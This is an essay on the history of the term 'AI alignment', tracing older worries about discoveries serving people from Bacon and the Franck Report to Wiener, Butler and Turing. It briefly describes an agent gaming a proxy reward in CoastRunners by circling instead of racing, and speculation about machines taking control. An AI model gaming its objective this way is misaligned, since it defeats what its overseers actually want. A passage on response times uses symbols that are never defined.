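# The Origin of the Term "Alignment" and Its Older Meanings

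## What "alignment" means and the problem it names

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend, or in ways that are good for people. It is also the name of the research field that works on this problem. Researchers adopted the name from 2014 onward, but the problem is one form of a much older one. A discovery can give people a new power without determining what they will use it for, or whether what they make with it will do what they wanted.

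A technology can cause harm because people use it to do harm or because it has effects nobody intended. Nuclear fission can power a city or destroy it, and a bomb that destroys one has worked as its makers intended. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone. The chemicals met that goal, but they also thinned the ozone layer, even though nobody misused them. AI can cause both kinds of harm. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) accordingly treats AI as part of the long debate about technology and values, and points to a gap that can open between what people ask of a technology and what it helps bring about.

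### What is aligned, and to what

English took "align" from the French *aligner*, to put in line, and Merriam-Webster's *Align* dates the first known use to about 1693. Whatever is in line is in line with something, and the figurative uses also imply that second thing. Before separating three competing conceptions of AI alignment, *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes alignment as a binary relation, so "x is aligned" is incomplete without a y. Anyone using the word therefore has to specify what is being aligned and to what. Most of the public disagreement is about the second, though Jha and colleagues argue that researchers often disagree about the first as well.

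A mechanic who aligns a car's wheels adjusts their angles, relative to each other and to the car's frame, to match the manufacturer's figures. The mechanic can measure how far off the wheels are. Those figures are chosen to keep the car running straight and reduce tyre wear, and a racing team may set different angles because it wants something else from the car.

The answers are less clear for managers and shareholders. Shareholders own a company, and the managers who run it have interests of their own. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) lists, among the duties of a company's board, aligning executives' pay with the longer-term interests of "the company and its shareholders". Strictly, the board aligns the pay and hopes that the executives' conduct will follow, which it may not. The interests of the company and its shareholders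 can also differ, because what suits a company over twenty years may not suit everyone who holds its shares today.

In research policy, the *Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* (2014) calls for "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society". This means aligning what scientists and firms choose to study and build. Values, needs and expectations can conflict, since a public may expect a cure that is decades away but need better sanitation now. A society's needs also can't be measured directly. The declaration describes an "on-going process" in which researchers and the public answer to each other, with no fixed target.

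An AI system that recommends videos may do just what its designers wanted, which is to collect clicks, and leave its users unable to put the phone down. It is then aligned with the company but not with its users. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes that a system can be well aligned relative to one party and misaligned relative to another, and that it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without reference to a particular party. Even without accepting the whole argument, one can see that the claim "the model is aligned" is incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

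The bare relation also leaves open which side should move. The mechanic moves the wheels and leaves the frame alone, and people who work on AI usually assume that the system will change. But the system might change people's values instead. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. A system that talked its users into liking whatever it did would end up in agreement with them, but hardly anyone would count that as success. The phrase "value alignment" adds to the confusion. A participant in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* objected that it can suggest two parties, each with values, moving towards each other.

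### Objective functions and proxies

Because engineers cannot build "what we want" into a machine directly, they write an objective function, a rule that gives a number to each possible result, and build the system to maximize that number. When the rule ranks outcomes, it is often called a utility function. The number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the engineers care about.

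Let *U(x)* be how good a result *x* really is for the people concerned, and *P(x)* the number the system maximises. The system searches for the *x* with the highest *P*, without considering *U*. *P* and *U* may rise and fall together in every case that anyone has checked and still diverge at the highest values of *P*, which are the ones the system is searching for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that even an almost correct proxy can have a disastrous optimum. His small-scale example is an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which pushing harder on a proxy first improved the result people wanted and then made it worse.

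LaCroix works through a case with more at stake. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen.

1. The stated aim is less crime.
2. The software's objective is to predict where crime is likely, which is already a proxy for that aim.
3. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, a proxy for the proxy.
4. Arrests depend heavily on where officers were patrolling.
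5. The software therefore sends more officers to districts that already had many, the officers make more arrests there, and the new arrests go into the next round of training.

The software may predict arrests very well throughout. Its failure shows up only when someone compares its objective with the aim in step 1.

Proxies are also used outside computing. The OECD document suggests tying executives' pay to measurable standards, such as total shareholder return (roughly, the rise in the share price plus dividends). This return is a proxy for the long-term interests it is supposed to serve, and an executive can raise it for a while at the expense of those interests.

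### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

"What people want" can mean several things. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday. The *instruction* is the request as worded, and the cheapest itinerary satisfies it even if it has two changes and lands just before midnight. The *intention* is what the traveller means to bring about, perhaps getting to a dinner that evening without overspending. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, and the traveller's booking history may reveal one for direct flights. A *value* is a standard by which the traveller judges what is good or right, including their own preferences. They may believe that people should take the train when they can, and feel a little ashamed of the flights they have booked.

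Gabriel considers each of these as a possible target for AI and finds problems with all of them. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can be ill-informed or wicked. Großmann adds that nobody can observe an intention, and that the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the intention beforehand, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. That seems right, and it matters for every later definition that relies on what an operator "wants".

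Many different preferences can fit the same behaviour, so records of behaviour are a less solid guide to preferences than they seem. Our traveller may book direct flights because they dislike airports or because an employer pays. People also choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the everyday example of someone clicking on a link when doing so neither benefits them nor reflects their values. An assistant could instead follow what a person would prefer if rational and well informed. Gabriel objects that such a person could still prefer something cruel, and that nobody can observe these hypothetical preferences. Another option is to follow the person's *interest*, meaning what is actually good for them. The assistant would then refuse to help with self-harm, but it might still help someone steal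 if stealing were in their interest.

Gabriel ends up favouring values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. There is still dispute about what a value is. For Gabriel, values are roughly facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises this as too vague to use and borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. This definition is more practical because a researcher can ask people about choices they have made and which criteria guided them. It helps to find out what somebody's values are, but not whether those values are good.

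*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as evidence of values and as proxies for them, but should not be the goal in themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, ignores this difference between preferences and values. People rate a model's answers, and developers train it towards the higher-rated ones. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the method treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste the same way.

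### The problem and the word have separate histories

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel and Großmann both cite this remark as an early statement of the AI problem, though it doesn't contain the word "alignment". Car mechanics use the word for adjusting wheels, which is unrelated to the AI problem.

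Historians of political thought face the same difficulty. *Anachronism* (Liberty Matters, 2019) gives the example of the Levellers, radicals of the English Civil War. They had an idea of active membership in a national political community, which we now call citizenship, but they apparently used the word "citizen" only for members of town corporations. A historian who searched their pamphlets for the word would miss the idea and, if they gave the word its modern meaning, would misread the pamphlets too. Similarly, a search for "alignment" would miss Wiener and return many tyre manuals, while a history of the worry alone could not explain why researchers chose this word over the alternatives.

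Skinner (1969) took a more radical view in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. He mocked historians who credit old writers with modern doctrines on the strength of a "chance similarity of terminology". One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, who in the fourteenth century made some remarks, taken from Aristotle, about rulers who execute laws and peoples who make them. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, a debate that did not exist when he wrote. Skinner concluded that philosophy has no perennial problems, "only individual answers to individual questions". If Skinner is right, no single problem of alignment runs from the seventeenth century to the present.

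The objection counts against any history that credits earlier thinkers for nearly arriving at AI safety. It is weaker against a history that describes what a writer was worried about, in that writer's own terms, before making comparisons. People can face a common difficulty while asking different questions, as Wiener and the makers of refrigerants did.

### Descent, analogy and resemblance

When a later use of "alignment" looks like an earlier one, there are three possibilities, and they call for different evidence.

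Direct descent means that the later writer took the word, in that sense, from the earlier use. Showing this requires dated documents for both uses and something that connects them: a citation, a draft in which the new word replaces an old one, or the testimony of someone who was there. Skinner's stricter standard for influence requires that the later writer knew the earlier work and could not have found the idea elsewhere or thought of it independently. Skinner admitted that the last condition is very hard to meet. For an ordinary English word it is close to impossible, so a claim of descent will usually rest on drafts and testimony.

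Both have limits, as the AI case shows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had been calling its subject "Friendly AI". A participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined* reports that its drafts still used that name on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The drafts date the change to within a month but don't show where the word came from, and they had earlier included looser phrases about AI "aligned with the intentions of its programmers". The same participant remembers the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the term to MIRI that year. Another reports asking Russell at an event, where he denied coining it. The two accounts may both be true, because Russell could have suggested a term he hadn't invented. Shapiro and Shachter's use of "value alignment" in a 2002 paper is consistent with that, although a commenter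 in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* said only that the paper might have prompted Russell's phrase, "or not".

Deliberate analogy is easier to prove because the writer usually announces it. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them. Here the user or company is the principal and the AI system is the agent. LaCroix says the comparison breaks down because a human agent has interests of their own, while an AI system, on this account, has only the objectives that people gave it. This is good evidence of what LaCroix drew on in 2026, but not that anyone borrowed the word "alignment" from economics in 2014.

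The remaining possibility is that the AI term resembles an older use of the word but doesn't derive from it. In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about "aligning actions", such as excuses and apologies, by which people repair a mismatch between what they have done and what their culture expects. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, thinks the word has this same sense in AI. He looked for a citation in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and found none, but his search was quick and its main text was a talk transcript with no bibliography. The evidence so far shows only a resemblance, though a single letter or footnote could still establish a connection.

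Coincidence is also more likely than it may seem. In Language Log's *Alignment*, Liberman compared search counts for scholarly works containing the word. They rose about 64-fold, from 19,000 for 1970–74 to 1.22 million for 2010–14, while counts for the everyday word "results" rose less than fourfold. The figures are rough and cover every sense of "alignment", but two fields could adopt a word this common independently. The Rome conference met from 19 to 21 November 2014, and MIRI's drafts had changed by that same week, but nothing in either set of documents connects the two.

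### Main dates

The order below is chronological and implies no descent from one entry to the next.

- **1620:** Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* makes the improvement of human life the goal of the sciences.
- **About 1693:** First known use of "align" in English.
- **1960:** Wiener warns about machines with the wrong purpose.
- **1974:** The game Dungeons & Dragons uses "alignment" for a character's moral outlook.
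- **1976:** Stokes and Hewitt publish "Aligning Actions". In the same year the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling publish their theory of conflicts between managers and owners.
- **2002:** Shapiro and Shachter use "value alignment" in a paper at an AI conference.
- **2014:** Russell writes of value alignment in an essay, MIRI drops "Friendly AI" for "aligned AI", and the Rome conference calls for aligning research with society.
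- **2016:** "AI alignment" begins to appear as a set phrase, by the account of Jha and colleagues.
- **2022:** OpenAI's InstructGPT paper describes language models as "not aligned with their users".
- **2026:** Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue that the field's different meanings of "alignment" compete with one another.

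## Thinkers who asked how discoveries could be made to serve people

In 1605 Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and politician who wanted to reform the sciences, complained that people usually pursued knowledge for the wrong reasons. Some were curious, some wanted to win arguments or look clever, and most wanted money. Bacon thought they should pursue it for the glory of God and "the relief of man's estate", where "estate" means the condition in which people live. He worried that profit would distract researchers from this goal, as Atalanta in the Greek myth lost a race because she stopped to pick up a golden ball.

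Good intentions in the researcher don't determine what other people do with the result. Bacon came to that difficulty later, in a story.

### Bacon's college and its oath

Bacon's *New Atlantis*, unfinished when he died in 1626, describes an island with a research college called Salomon's House. His chaplain William Rawley, who published the story, introduced the college as a place for producing marvellous works "for the benefit of man". It has thirty-six fellows. Twelve travel abroad, pretending to come from other countries, and bring back books and experiments. Others try new experiments or arrange the results in tables, and three "Benefactors" look through everybody's work for practical uses. The fellows then meet to decide which inventions to publish and which to conceal. They all swear an oath of secrecy, though they tell the state some of their secrets.

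Bacon had been Lord Chancellor, so it is surprising that he let a body of scientists keep secrets from the government. He gave them no rule for deciding what to withhold. According to *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a later commentary, the fathers of the house weigh the consequences of each invention and hold back what might be harmful. That may be what Bacon had in mind, but the father who describes the custom says only that they conceal what they "think fit to keep secret". They do make weapons, including guns more violent than Europe's greatest cannons and fires that burn in water, and their gallery of inventors has a statue of the monk who supposedly discovered gunpowder. They pray every day that their discoveries will be turned to good uses.

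The arrangement depends on the fathers being wise and agreeing with one another. Rawley reported that Bacon had also meant to write a body of laws for the island but put the task aside to collect natural history, so Bacon never explained in the story who would restrain the college if its fellows were foolish or corrupt. Early supporters of the Royal Society, which natural philosophers founded in London in 1660, saw Salomon's House as its model. The Society adopted shared experiments but not the general oath of secrecy, and in 1665 its secretary began printing results in a journal that anyone could buy.

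### Haldane and Russell on whose ends science serves

J. B. S. Haldane, a Cambridge biochemist, had fought in the First World War and seen what chemists and engineers contributed to it. In February 1923 he read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. The paper, published as *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), begins with a bombardment in which the masses of smoke looked like the protagonists and the few visible men like their servants. Haldane doubted that anyone would stop research, because capitalists profited from it and rival nations needed it, so he thought people would have to learn to live with the results.

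Haldane thought discoveries could serve people, provided that "mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He believed that virtues are matters of degree and each suits a certain scale of human power. When inventors change the scale, conduct that used to be good can become bad. Patience during an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, when it became punishable neglect. Patriotism, once admirable, had become ruinous with new weapons. Haldane expected the harm to grow until ordinary people found it intolerable and removed the cause. He credited the League of Nations to the chemists and aviation pioneers who had made war unbearable, since idealists had preached against war for centuries with little effect. He thought another world war or two might be necessary to convince the majority. If such a war wrecked the chance of world government, people might have to wait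 a couple of thousand years for another chance, which he called a negligible period to a student of geology.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) answered with *Icarus or The Future of Science*, named after Daedalus's son, who learned to fly and died as a result. Russell feared that science would increase the power of dominant groups instead of making people happy. He argued that knowledge helps people satisfy their desires but doesn't improve those desires. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, and their descendants, domestic dogs, overeat when food is plentiful. In the same way, people have kept instincts of rivalry that industry now lets them indulge on a huge scale. Russell thought people had used the gains in productivity first to support a larger population, then to live more comfortably, and then to wage war. The telegraph and the railway had also strengthened those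 already in power, who could now send orders from the centre and troops against anyone who disobeyed.

Russell's most convincing argument was about who would administer a new improvement. He thought reformers imagine that people like themselves will be in charge, but the work passes to the average official. His example was sterilising people whom the state thought unfit to be parents. He expected the state to use it first against what people then called imbecility, and he approved of that use, a view that was common among educated people at the time and is repellent now. But he predicted that officials would soon treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility.

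He then imagined that physiologists had discovered an injection that made people kind. They could save the world by kidnapping all its rulers on one day and injecting them. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting recruits with ferocity. So a technique for improving people's purposes is useful only if someone with good purposes already controls it.

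Haldane and Russell were partly arguing about different things. Russell distinguished the power science gives people to satisfy their desires from its effect on their outlook, and he set the effect on outlook almost entirely aside to keep his subject manageable. Haldane's hopes depended on science changing people's outlook. He pointed out that as medicine lengthened lives, religion came to put less weight on a good death and more on a good life. That shift is hard to explain as rulers getting their way, and it shows that science can change what people value. Haldane had much less evidence that the change would come in time or be for the better.

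Both men hoped for a world government. Haldane expected revulsion against war to produce one, while Russell thought it more likely that one group, perhaps the United States, would impose it by force and rule cruelly at first. Neither prediction came true in the following decades. The League failed to prevent a second world war, and the United Nations, which replaced it, left nations in control of their own armies.

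### Szilard tries to keep a discovery quiet

Haldane had remarked in passing that he didn't much believe in the commercial prospects of "induced radio-activity". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce such power while crossing a road in London. Stuart Russell retold the story in a 2014 essay about AI.

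Szilard's idea was a chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases two neutrons, each of which strikes another nucleus. The number of neutrons doubles at each step, so one neutron becomes 2ⁿ after *n* steps. If every neutron split a nucleus, about eighty steps would split a kilogram of uranium, all within a tiny fraction of a second.

In 1933 Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but he saw that such a reaction could be used in a bomb, and he had recently fled Nazi Germany. He applied for a patent and, because patents are normally public, assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. His aim was more modest than Bacon's. He wanted to keep the discovery from the Nazis, and he hoped that a small number of physicists could do so by staying silent.

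Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. Early in 1939 Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, asking him to withhold his results if he found that splitting uranium released neutrons. On 3 March Szilard and a colleague in New York found such neutrons themselves. He later recalled having little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief". Joliot-Curie's group did not agree to keep quiet and published that spring, which left the Americans little reason to withhold their own results.

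In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold fission research from publication more broadly, with mixed results. They withheld a measurement suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

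Szilard first argued for keeping the discovery secret because he feared what others would do with it. The same fear then led him to advocate building an American bomb, and in 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon.

### The Franck Report

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. On 2 June, the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American bomb project, about the advice a government committee was preparing. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the briefing prompted a burst of activity in which seven scientists, including Szilard, wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences under the physicist James Franck.

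Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, began with their own responsibility. Scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, they wrote, but the danger was now far greater, and only a small group of citizens knew about it. They went on to consider how the United States might protect itself without an agreement with other countries:

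- **Secrecy.** British, French and Soviet physicists already knew the basic facts, so secrecy could protect the country for a few years at most.
- **Control of uranium.** The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land. It was most unlikely to have no large deposits of its own.
- **A larger stockpile.** More bombs would not prevent a surprise attack, and an enemy who feared being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first.
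- **Dispersal.** The government could scatter factories and people until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. The scientists admitted that the difficulties were "staggering".

This left an international agreement, which would need trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it on a city without warning would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They also argued that if an agreement was impossible, the United States should delay the start of an arms race while it built up a real stockpile, and that showing everyone the bomb worked was the quickest way to start the race.

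The government did not take their advice. Four senior physicists, including Compton, reported on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Officials censored the Franck Report before releasing it in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that several of the cuts had no technical justification. One removed a passage on how using the bomb might destroy the chance of an agreement. Wellerstein also deciphered a sentence that someone had inked and typed over. In it, the scientists wrote that early use without warning might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of "nascent".

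The report's forecast was good. Franck and his colleagues thought that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped the Soviets, so the test doesn't show that published physics alone would have been enough. The proposal for a demonstration is harder to judge, because Stalin's government already knew about the project from its spies and may not have been much reassured by an invitation to watch.

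In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control uranium and atomic plants, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms. A 1968 treaty set up a partial system, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while five kept theirs. In a retrospective on the Franck Report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Vaynman (2005) wrote that the report's questions about fissile material and the arms race were still unresolved after sixty years.

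### A public appeal and a private refusal

Bertrand Russell returned to the problem after the invention of the hydrogen bomb. In 1955 he wrote what is now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein signed a few days before his death. Nine other scientists signed it, including Joliot-Curie. The manifesto asks governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. It treats a ban on nuclear weapons as useful but insufficient, because countries at war would start making them again whatever they had promised in peacetime.

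In *Icarus*, Russell had thought that the purposes of the powerful were mostly evil and that only kindness could help. The manifesto also appeals to people's common humanity, but its request to governments relies on self-interest, since no government can get what it wants from a war that kills everyone. Self-interest is a more reliable motive than kindness, although it works only while rulers believe that they would lose. The signatories' appeal led to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but governments kept their hydrogen bombs and did not renounce war.

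Norbert Wiener had made a smaller attempt, by withholding his own work. During the war he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which involves predicting where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. A researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles would only be used to kill foreign civilians, and he did not intend to publish any more work that militarists could use to do damage.

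Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, so his refusal was largely a formal protest. He kept his later work away from the military, but engineers at his university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went on to design the guidance system for the Polaris nuclear missile. One scientist's refusal can stop a project only if nobody else can do the work. It may still set an example for others, which is presumably why Wiener had the letter published.

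### Are discoveries neutral?

One could object that these thinkers worried about the wrong thing, because discoveries are neutral and only their users need correcting. Bacon had already made this argument in *The New Organon* (*Novum Organum*, 1620). He told readers not to be troubled that people might put the arts and sciences to wicked or luxurious uses, since one could say the same of courage, strength, wealth and even light. He wrote that the human race should recover its power over nature, and that "sound reason and true religion" would govern how people used it.

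Franck and his colleagues expected that engineers could convert the wartime plants to producing power once governments had banned nuclear weapons. They also said the only obstacle to an agreement was that governments did not trust each other.

Two governments may distrust each other without wanting a war. With ordinary weapons, each can expect to survive a surprise attack and fight back. But if each has a few atomic bombs, whichever strikes first may destroy the other's cities and escape much of the retaliation. Franck and colleagues thought that no other kind of warfare gave the aggressor such an advantage. Each government now has a reason to strike early, if only because it suspects that the other has the same reason, even though neither has become more wicked. Haldane made a similar point in his remark about patriotism, that people whose morals haven't changed can do far more damage when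 they become more powerful.

Better users would help. But governments later reduced this danger without changing the users, by putting missiles in submarines, where an enemy could not easily destroy them in a first strike. A defender of neutrality can correctly answer that submarines, too, are only tools that someone chose to build, but in doing so gives up the claim that *only* the users need correcting.

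Moral education also takes generations, but only six and a half years passed between the first published report of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. Many of the people who worked on the bomb had decent motives, above all the fear that Germany would build one first. It isn't obvious how improving their characters further would have changed the outcome.

Bacon also overlooked a political difficulty. He ranked three ambitions: to extend one's own power, to extend one's country's power, and, noblest of all, to extend the power of the human race over nature. The third is possible only if the human race can hold power as a body. In 1945 the United States government held the atomic bomb, and no institution existed that could hold it for everyone. Franck and his colleagues asked governments to create one.

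Fission has no purpose of its own, but that doesn't mean the people who discover such things can leave the consequences to others. They may be the only ones who know what is coming early enough to do anything about it.

### What these discoveries lacked

People who work on AI face several of the same difficulties. They have to decide whose interests a new power should serve and who may withhold it. Companies and countries that would prefer to go slowly may hurry because they expect their rivals to. Russell's question about who will administer an improvement applies to any plan for putting good values into a machine.

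But in all the cases above, people feared the purposes of other people. If Bacon's wise fathers had controlled every bomb in the world, they could have left the bombs in storage, and there would have been little to fear beyond accidents and theft. The same fathers could agree completely on the purpose of an AI system and still get a result that none of them wanted, because the system would search for the highest score on an imperfect proxy for that purpose. Chlorofluorocarbons also did harm that nobody intended, but that harm did not come from a search for a high score.

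Haldane came close to the subject when he mentioned the novelist Samuel Butler's vision of machines that eventually replace people as masters of the planet, but he soon moved on to biology. Wiener came closer in his 1947 letter, because it concerned guided missiles, which steer towards a target and correct their own errors on the way. But he was objecting to the people who would choose the target.

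## Early warnings about machines with the wrong purpose

In 1947 Wiener objected to the people who would choose a missile's target. By 1960 he also worried that decent people might give a machine a target and discover too late that they had described it badly. Other writers had warned about machines before him, and more did so soon afterwards. The novelist Samuel Butler, the mathematician Alan Turing, Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good feared different things, though later accounts tend to treat their warnings as the same. A remedy for one of these fears could leave the others unaddressed.

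### Butler and Turing on machines taking over

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever. People selected machines by keeping and improving the ones that served them best. Butler's example of a vestigial organ was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, a remnant of a broad base that had once kept the heat off the table.

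If this went on, Butler thought, people would create their own successors. He didn't think the machines would mean harm. They would feel no greed or jealousy and would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. They would also have a reason to be kind, since they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. "Our interests are inseparable from theirs", he wrote. But he saw that the machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he expected people to help them reach that point out of self-interest.

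The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. Much of the letter is a joke (he looks forward to the courtship of steam engines), but it describes a real problem. Everyone who improves a machine gains from it, and machines end up in charge without anyone deciding that they should be. Better purposes would not have solved this problem, because Butler's machines were useful and good-natured from the start.

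Butler developed these ideas in his novel *Erewhon*, as *The Press* recalled in 1935. Turing mentioned the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Turing ended the talk there, without saying what goals the machines would have or how anyone might stop them. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his views on intelligent machines, reads the passage as about people's emotional response to the project, particularly among intellectuals who feared for their jobs. That may explain why the passage contains so little argument. Intelligence alone doesn't put anyone in charge, and Turing did not say what else the machines would need.

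### Wiener's argument about purposes

Wiener had written about the danger of leaving decisions to machines in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He returned to it in Chicago on 27 December 1959, in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal *Science* printed a version the following May. Many people assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in, and concluded that people could always step in and change what it was doing. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

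1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people, even when they are no more intelligent.
2. A machine that learns works out some of its own methods, so its designers may not understand what it is doing until it has finished.
3. People can prevent a disaster only if they learn that something is going wrong while they can still change it.
4. With some machines, therefore, people will be unable to interfere usefully once they have started them.
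5. Anyone who uses such a machine must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

The third step is that an off switch isn't enough, because an operator with a working switch may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who falls over because the brain receives no information about the body's position.

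People can prevent the harm only if they can notice the trouble, understand it and act before the harm becomes irreversible. A faster machine leaves them less time, and a machine with unfamiliar methods takes them longer to understand. A better switch shortens only the time they need to act. Wiener's example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. At 30 metres a second, a car 30 metres from the wall will reach it in one second, and excellent brakes won't help a driver who needs a second and a half to respond.

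The machine need not be very fast. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Here *h* is measured in months, but *u* is longer.

The conclusion applies only to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with, so one response is to avoid building them. Wiener took this response seriously in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. He observed that people normally get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when they need to. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He also approved of "failsafe" devices, such as a pump designed to empty itself when it breaks down instead of exploding. But an engineer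 can design a safe failure only for a danger that somebody has recognised, and a machine's purpose may turn out to be wrong in a way nobody expected.

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. A machine could not learn to fight one from experience, because enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first. Its programmers would have to use a war game whose rules define victory. If those rules left out something the country cared about, Wiener warned, the machine might sacrifice national survival for "a nominal victory on points." In the terms used earlier, the points are the proxy *P* and the country's real interests are *U*.

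Less than a month before he died, Wiener repeated the warning in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), an interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said that the criterion for winning had better be "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want". Nobody can follow that advice literally, because a machine needs some formal criterion to run. Later in the interview, he made a more practical suggestion: people should ask a machine what would happen if they pushed the nuclear button under many different circumstances, instead of asking it when to push the button. They could then make the decision themselves without reducing victory to a formula, though they would still have to trust the machine's predictions.

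In the same issue, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person. Bacon took the same view of the arts and sciences. Wiener's warning also covers responsible people, because a machine, unlike a knife, can search for ways to achieve a goal that its owner has described badly.

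### Programs that learned to play checkers

The evidence that machines could surprise their makers came largely from Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel reported in 1959 that, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a computer could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

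Wiener described the general method. The machine gives every legal move a "figure of merit", for example:

merit = *c* × command of the board + *m* × mobility + *n* × number of pieces

The machine then makes the move with the highest figure. Suppose one move scores 2 for command and nothing for the other features, while another scores 1 for command, 2 for mobility and 1 for pieces. If the weights *c*, *m* and *n* are 9, 4 and 4, the moves come to 18 and 21, and the machine makes the second. If the weights are 10, 3 and 2, the moves come to 20 and 18, and it makes the first. Wiener used these two sets of weights as an illustration; the scores are invented. A learning machine goes back over past games and adjusts the weights to favour the positions that tended to occur in games it won.

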